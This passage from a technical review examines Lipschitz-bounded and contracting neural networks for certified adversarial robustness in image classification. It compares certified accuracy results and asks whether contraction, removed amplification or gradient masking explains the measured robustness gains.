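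*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) uses this longest step and calls the result a Convex Potential Layer. Restricting a network to such layers still leaves it able to represent many functions. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that ReLU networks of this general kind can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a closed, bounded set. According to Brau and colleagues, it is unknown whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

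The step limit increases computing time, since larger weights require shorter steps and therefore more of them. In *Designing Stable Neural Networks using Convex Analysis and ODEs* (2023), a network for CIFAR-10 began training with 15 steps and later needed as many as 63. The time to process 512 images and compute the gradients rose from 20 to 83 milliseconds, about half the 163 milliseconds for training an ordinary ResNet on attacked images.

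*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) allows some layers to expand distances if contracting layers compensate for them. After each training iteration, its method adjusts the step lengths of both kinds of layer to keep their combination within the limit.

### Certificates on a real computer

A correct theorem can still yield a false certificate if the program computes L incorrectly. Many programs estimate ‖W‖ with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ. Brau and colleagues point out that this method approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. It also makes the step size h of a gradient-flow layer too large. If the estimate is 1% too low, h can be 2% above its limit and each layer can expand distances by 4%. Fifteen such layers could enlarge a perturbation by about 80%, but the certificate would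 still be calculated as if they could not enlarge it.

Brau and colleagues also report that researchers who formally verified a certifier found exploitable errors in the original GloRo program. In one demonstration, the program certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded.

A certifier that computes exactly can still issue false certificates, because the network it certifies rounds its numbers. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from a formally verified program whose proof treats the network's numbers as exact. Someone who controls the weights can exploit this to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's remedy keeps the usual Lipschitz constant and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can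 move the scores anywhere within the radius.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt has the strongest results in these years among Lipschitz-bounded classifiers. It uses orthogonal matrices, shifts parts of the image sideways to mix neighbouring positions, and takes absolute values as its activation. None of these operations can increase the distance between two inputs. LipNeXt has no attention layers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

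The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with radii in the ℓ2 norm for pixel values between 0 and 1. BRONet is a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues. Some networks were trained on additional images from a generative model.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex Potential Layers | 236 million | no | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
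| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Networks with a strict bound on every layer can therefore classify CIFAR-10 accurately. The amount of training data, as well as the bound, limits their certified accuracy. With the same architecture and size, additional training images raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Without those images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million weights improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.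 Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

The radii are small. A radius of 36/255 is about 0.14 in the ℓ2 norm. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a change of this size alters each value by about 0.65 of one brightness level out of 255. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, four times the largest radius in the table. Certificates against such attacks call for networks built for the ℓ∞ norm. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this case on CIFAR-10.

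On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, certified accuracy is much lower. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network with 2 billion weights for each of two radii:

| Network | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, with generated images | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet, an earlier network | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

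The two LipNeXt networks show that training for a larger margin lowers clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The network trained for radius 1 has a clean accuracy 16 points lower than the one trained for the smaller radius.

Randomized smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, does better at large radii. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a hybrid method with smoothing noise that certifies 32.7% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5, with a clean accuracy of 72.3%. On CIFAR-10, it certifies 44.3% at radius 0.75, about the same share as LipNeXt without generated images certifies at 0.42. Smoothing also limits a Lipschitz constant. According to Brau and colleagues, adding noise with standard deviation s and suitably transforming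 the vote shares gives scores with a constant of 1/s for any original network. But a program can only estimate the vote shares from a sample of noisy copies, so these certificates hold with a chosen level of confidence and take many runs of the network, while a Lipschitz-bounded network gives a deterministic certificate in one run.

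## Do the measured gains come from contraction?

Zakwan and colleagues' two studies of contracting image classifiers compare their accuracy on altered test images with that of similar networks that are not constrained to contract. Neither study provides certificates. Higher accuracy shows that a network tolerates those alterations better. This may be due to contraction, but it may also be due to a side effect of the training method or an attack that missed the damaging perturbations.

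### The Hamiltonian network under noise

In 2022, Zakwan and colleagues trained three kinds of network on MNIST, each with 4, 8 and 12 layers. Every network had a convolutional encoder and a linear readout, and the layers between them formed an ordinary ResNet, the damped Hamiltonian network that contracts by design, or a Hamiltonian network without damping. The researchers then added noise to the test images. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels white or black. The table shows accuracy at the stronger of two noise levels, which was a variance of 0.2 (standard deviation 0.45) for Gaussian noise and 20% of pixels for salt-and-pepper noise.

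| Layers | Network | Clean | Gaussian | Salt and pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ResNet | 97.0% | 52.6% | 42.0% |
| 4 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 94.6% | 26.7% | 23.8% |
| 4 | Contracting Hamiltonian | 92.4% | 77.7% | 63.8% |
| 8 | ResNet | 97.3% | 30.6% | 28.1% |
| 8 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 95.2% | 49.9% | 45.6% |
| 8 | Contracting Hamiltonian | 89.0% | 81.9% | 72.2% |
| 12 | ResNet | 96.9% | 34.0% | 29.8% |
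| 12 | Undamped Hamiltonian | 95.2% | 23.5% | 22.8% |
| 12 | Contracting Hamiltonian | 89.8% | 81.0% | 72.8% |

With eight layers, Gaussian noise lowered the contracting network's accuracy by 7 percentage points and the ResNet's by 67. But the ResNet is a poor comparison, because its layers use a different formula and take steps of length 1, while the contracting network takes steps of 0.1. The undamped Hamiltonian network, which also takes steps of 0.1, is a better control. Adding damping raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 32 points at eight layers and by more than 50 at the other two depths.

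Damping also lowered accuracy on the training images, from 95.3% to 89.6% at eight layers. The damped network had therefore learned a cruder function of the image, and a crude classifier can tolerate noise whether or not its trajectories converge. The contraction theorem explains little of the gain, because for weights of ordinary size it guarantees that these networks shrink the gap between trajectories by only 1% or 2%.

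The undamped network's scores also vary erratically with depth. Each score is an average over ten noisy copies of the test set, which does not capture differences between training runs. Those differences can be large. In the 2025 study, the scores of plain networks that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of 21 points under Gaussian noise.

Zakwan and colleagues ran no adversarial attack in 2022 and left the question to later work.

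### Ten seeds with the filter penalty

Zakwan and colleagues included attacks in their 2025 experiments and repeated each training run with ten random seeds. They trained their MNIST network with and without the filter penalty, using ρ = 2 and ten Euler steps up to T = 0.1. They did the same on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, but with 16 channels instead of 8.

The table gives mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation over the ten seeds. For Gaussian noise, the first column gives the standard deviation of the noise, not the variance as in the 2022 paper.

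| Test images | MNIST, plain | MNIST, penalty | Fashion, plain | Fashion, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98 ± 0.3 | 98 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.1 | 88 ± 0.2 |
| Gaussian 0.1 | 65 ± 23 | 94 ± 4 | 75 ± 4 | 85 ± 1 |
| Gaussian 0.2 | 45 ± 21 | 79 ± 8 | 47 ± 4 | 72 ± 2 |
| Gaussian 0.3 | 37 ± 16 | 62 ± 12 | 35 ± 4 | 55 ± 4 |
| Salt and pepper 10% | 76 ± 9 | 88 ± 4 | 69 ± 2 | 75 ± 2 |
| Salt and pepper 30% | 42 ± 8 | 48 ± 8 | 38 ± 5 | 42 ± 5 |
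| FGSM 0.03 | 42 ± 9 | 68 ± 4 | 13 ± 1 | 28 ± 2 |
| PGD 0.02 | 63 ± 12 | 86 ± 2 | 29 ± 1 | 47 ± 3 |
| PGD 0.03 | 36 ± 11 | 66 ± 4 | 11 ± 1 | 26 ± 2 |

The penalty left clean accuracy unchanged and raised accuracy under every alteration. The largest gains on MNIST were 34 points under Gaussian noise and 30 points under PGD. The corresponding gains on Fashion-MNIST were 25 and 18 points. The penalty helped least against heavy salt-and-pepper noise, where the gains of 4 to 6 points were no larger than the spread between seeds.

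Zakwan and colleagues also trained penalised networks with larger filters. On MNIST the results hardly changed. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under Gaussian noise of 0.2 fell from 72% with 3-by-3 filters to 65% with 5-by-5 and 61% with 7-by-7. They compared all of these networks with the same plain 3-by-3 network, so the results don't show how much the penalty contributes at the larger sizes.

### A guarantee of 10%

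If the trained filters pass the contraction test, these settings guarantee only that a gap shrinks to at most 90% of its size. If the plain network neither shrinks nor stretches gaps, a network that contracts at the guaranteed rate would respond to a perturbation of 0.03 as the plain network responds to one of 0.027. Interpolating between the plain network's PGD scores on MNIST at 0.02 and 0.03 gives an accuracy of about 44% at 0.027, whereas the penalised network scored 66%.

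The measured gains correspond to a much larger reduction in the size of the perturbation. On MNIST, the penalised network did slightly better under PGD at 0.03 than the plain network at 0.02 (66% against 63%). Under Gaussian noise, it did almost as well at 0.3 as the plain network did at 0.1 (62% against 65%). The penalty thus helped about as much as shrinking the attack by a third or the noise by nearly two thirds.

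The real contraction may have been stronger than guaranteed, because the guarantee assumes the least favourable slopes. In the earlier two-neuron example, only about 23% of a gap remains at T = 0.1 where the activation is steep. Zakwan and colleagues do not report how fast their trained networks contract, or whether the final filters pass the test.

Raising the target contraction rate ρ barely changed average accuracy, whether the digits were clean, noisy or attacked with FGSM. If stronger contraction made the network more robust, a larger ρ should have helped. The experiment used ten networks for each of seven values of ρ from 0.1 to 15, a range over which the guaranteed limit on the remaining gap falls from 99.5% to 47%. Changing the weight of the penalty in the training loss from 0.1 to 50 made no clear difference either.

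The unbounded readout may partly explain this by cancelling the extra shrinkage. The filters may also have failed to meet the stricter targets. But a network trained with ρ = 0.1, which requires almost no contraction, was about as robust as the others, so the robustness gain can't depend on a high target rate.

### Contracting, or merely not amplifying

A simpler explanation is that the plain network amplifies perturbations and the penalty mostly prevents this. If the plain dynamics triple a gap, a network that only preserves distances ends with a gap 33% as large as the plain network's. Contraction at the guaranteed rate would lower this to 30%, so nearly all of the benefit would come from removing growth.

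The plain network in Zakwan and colleagues' 2025 study seems to have been unusually fragile. In *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Yan, Du and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network and a neural ODE on MNIST with ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Both were about 98% accurate under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2. At that noise level, Zakwan and colleagues' plain network was 45% accurate and their penalised network was 79% accurate. Under an FGSM attack of size 0.15, Yan and colleagues' networks classified 63% and 84% of the digits correctly. The 2025 networks scored 42% and 68% under an attack of size 0.03, a fifth as large.

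The architectures differ. Yan and colleagues also counted only images that their networks had classified correctly before the perturbation, but this makes little difference because clean accuracy was around 99.5%. Zakwan and colleagues trained their plain network without a weight penalty, using the Adam optimiser at an initial learning rate of 0.05, which is 50 times the usual default. Both choices may have allowed large weights, which could strongly amplify perturbations.

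Guglielmi and colleagues started from a more robust baseline and found a smaller gain. Their plain neural ODE had 79.7% accuracy on MNIST under FGSM attacks of size 0.03. They trained another version, shifting its weights so that the distance between two trajectories could not grow but did not have to shrink, and it reached 87.4%. The difference was larger at size 0.06, with 34.3% for the plain model and 57.7% for the modified one.

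Preventing distances from growing was not always enough, though. Guglielmi and colleagues also tested a gradient flow, which never increases distances, but it scored 74.4% at 0.03, below the plain network. This was partly because its clean accuracy was only 93.2%.

The differential equation alone also poorly explains their results for different step lengths. Long Euler steps can make gaps grow, yet the shifted network scored 63.5% under FGSM at 0.06 with steps of 0.33, compared with 58.8% with steps of 0.01. The longer steps did lower clean accuracy, by about two points.

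De Marinis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about amplification. They compared their minimal correction of the weights, which usually allows some growth, with two methods that allow none, the gradient-flow equation and the uniform shift. The table shows accuracy under FGSM.

| Dataset | Attack size | Plain | Gradient flow | Uniform shift | Limited growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
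| MNIST | 0.06 | 49.5% | 74.5% | 75.3% | 83.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 42.0% | 62.9% | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 32.1% | 41.0% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| SVHN | 0.012 | 28.2% | 47.9% | 48.2% | 53.3% |

Networks allowed to amplify perturbations slightly did better than networks that were not on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, Fashion-MNIST, the uniform shift beat the minimal correction by a point, but a version of the minimal correction that changes only the diagonal weights reached 68.3%. On MNIST, the two stricter methods also lost about seven points of clean accuracy, while the minimal correction lost none. If contraction itself produced the robustness, we would expect the stricter methods to do better.

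The comparison favours the minimal correction in some respects. De Marinis and colleagues chose the growth limit separately for each attack size, so the scores at different sizes can come from different networks. They also fixed the norm of the corrected network's readout at 1 but did not constrain the plain network's readout, so some of the gain may come from the readout. Both of their attacks, FGSM and its ℓ2 counterpart, take a single step.

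Ordinary weight decay can also reduce amplification considerably. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, measured the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the pixels of MNIST images. For a small convolutional network trained without any penalty, the Jacobian's Frobenius norm was 32.9. Weight decay reduced it to 4.6, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 98.9% to 99.2%. So when a method improves on a network trained without any penalty, weight decay might have produced the same gain.

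### A stabilised network and its solver

Gradient masking can also improve scores under PGD, and it probably explains the success of an earlier attempt to make neural ODEs robust through stability. Yan and colleagues found their neural ODE more robust than their convolutional network, and attributed this to the fact that ODE trajectories cannot cross. But this keeps a perturbed trajectory between its neighbours only in one dimension, since in two or more it can go around them.

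Huang and colleagues tried a stronger property in 2020. Each block of their stabilised network has two state vectors, x and z, which act on each other with opposite signs:

dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx)

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz)

If the damping γ is positive and the activation σ always increases, all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts. Huang and colleagues conclude from this alone that distances cannot grow, but that does not follow. Suppose x and z are single numbers, with W = 10, γ = 0.1 and activation slopes of 1 for x and 0.1 for z. Both eigenvalues have negative real parts, but a gap that starts in z grows to about three times its initial length within half a unit of time. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments, where γ was zero.

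The network did very well on CIFAR-10 against a 20-step PGD attack of size 0.031, even without adversarial training. Huang and colleagues also tried a ResNet with only its first layer replaced by a stabilised block, and compared both networks with a ResNet trained on attacked images by TRADES. They then added two attacks that do not rely on the gradient of the usual loss. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack works on the difference between class scores, while SPSA estimates a direction without gradients, from the network's scores on randomly shifted copies of the image.

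| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised throughout | 89.4% | 61.6% | 24.3% | 11.2% | 15.1% |
| Stabilised first layer | 91.6% | 62.4% | 55.4% | 0% | 11.7% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% | 39.8% | 66.0% |

SPSA uses less information than PGD, so it should do less damage to a network with usable gradients. It does less damage than PGD to the ResNet trained with TRADES, but more to both stabilised networks. The stabilised networks' high scores under PGD therefore reflect a failure of that attack.

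Huang and colleagues traced this failure to the solver. In a larger network with a stabilised first layer, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 71.2% with the adaptive solver Dopri5 and 0% with either of two fixed-step solvers, Euler and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method. For an ordinary neural ODE, accuracy was 42.7% with Dopri5 and 0% with the fixed-step solvers.

An adaptive solver's steps depend on the input, so changing the image also changes the computation. In one case, Dopri5 crossed the interval from 0 to 1 in two steps that met at 0.262. After 1,000 attack iterations, they met at 0.244. Huang and colleagues suggest that such shifts disturb the gradients PGD follows. Tightening the solver's error tolerance from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered accuracy only from 71.2% to 63.9%, so a loose tolerance can't be the whole explanation.

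The solver comparison is also weak evidence of masking because the fixed-step networks may have been less robust as well as easier to attack. Their solvers crossed the whole interval in one step of length 1, and an Euler step always increases the distance between trajectories in a system that should only rotate the gap between them. The CW and SPSA results are stronger evidence, because those attacks succeeded against networks that used the adaptive solver.

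### Fixed steps and transferred attacks

The 2025 networks avoid this problem because they use Euler steps of fixed length 0.01. Zakwan and colleagues also ran a transfer test on MNIST, in which they prepared attacks against the plain network and applied the resulting images to the penalised one. If the penalty had hidden useful gradients, these transferred attacks might have done more damage than direct ones, as they did with SODEF.

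| Attack on the penalised network | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, direct | 94.8% | 84.9% | 68.0% |
| FGSM, transferred | 96.9% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| PGD, direct | 94.7% | 84.0% | 64.9% |
| PGD, transferred | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.3% |

Direct attacks did more damage at every size, and direct PGD did at least as much damage as direct FGSM, so the penalised network shows neither of two common signs of masking. The gains under random noise are stronger evidence. Noise doesn't use gradients, so masking cannot explain why accuracy rose from 45% to 79%. The penalty must have made the networks less sensitive to at least some perturbations.

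The transfer test still doesn't rule out masking under attack. Transferred attacks are often weak because two networks make different mistakes, and a fragile plain network may have weaknesses that the penalised one doesn't share. Attacks prepared on another penalised network, or on a conventional one trained with weight decay, would be a harder test. Athalye and colleagues caution that their signs of masking may not identify every case.

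PGD can also fail against a network with no solver. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on machine learning for voting, tested several iterative attacks, including PGD, on a ResNet. Masking weakened all of them when they used the cross-entropy loss. One of them left the network with 16% accuracy even when it could change every pixel by the full range from black to white, which should have reduced accuracy to zero.

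Zakwan and colleagues tested attacks only up to size 0.03 and don't state how many steps their PGD attack took. The number of steps affects measured robustness. Increasing it from 20 to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of Huang and colleagues' fully stabilised network by 37 points.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Stronger attacks would show how much of the 30-point gain under PGD is real. AutoAttack would suit this because it includes an attack that doesn't use gradients and, as *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) notes, has no parameters to tune. The attack size should also increase until accuracy reaches zero. As another check, Athalye and colleagues suggest sampling 100,000 or more random points around an image. If random search finds a misclassified point where the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack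 has failed.

Even a gain that survives these attacks could have a cause other than contraction. One could look for the cause without further training by running a clean image and its attacked version through each network and measuring the distance between them after the encoder, after the dynamics and at the scores. Dividing each distance by the previous one gives the amplification of each block. If the dynamics multiply the distance by 3 in the plain network and by 1 in the penalised one, the penalty works by removing amplification. If the factors are 1 and 0.3, it works by contraction. If they are similar, the improvement comes from the encoder, the readout or the margin.

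New training runs could then test the penalty against simpler ones by training the same neural ODE with well-tuned weight decay, and separately with a penalty on the Jacobian of the whole network. For the Jacobian penalty, Hoffman and colleagues estimate the Jacobian's size from a single random combination of the scores, which raised training time on MNIST by only about 30%. In their own comparison under noise, PGD and CW attacks, this penalty made the network more robust than weight decay or dropout did, although it does not require any part of the network to contract.

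Another control would use negative values of ρ, which let gaps grow at a limited rate. With ρ = −20 and T = 0.1, a gap could grow by a factor of at most 2.7. If a network trained this way is as robust as one trained with ρ = 2, contraction does not explain the penalty's benefit. If robustness improves only when ρ is positive, and the improvement remains when the readout's norm is fixed, contraction is the more likely cause.
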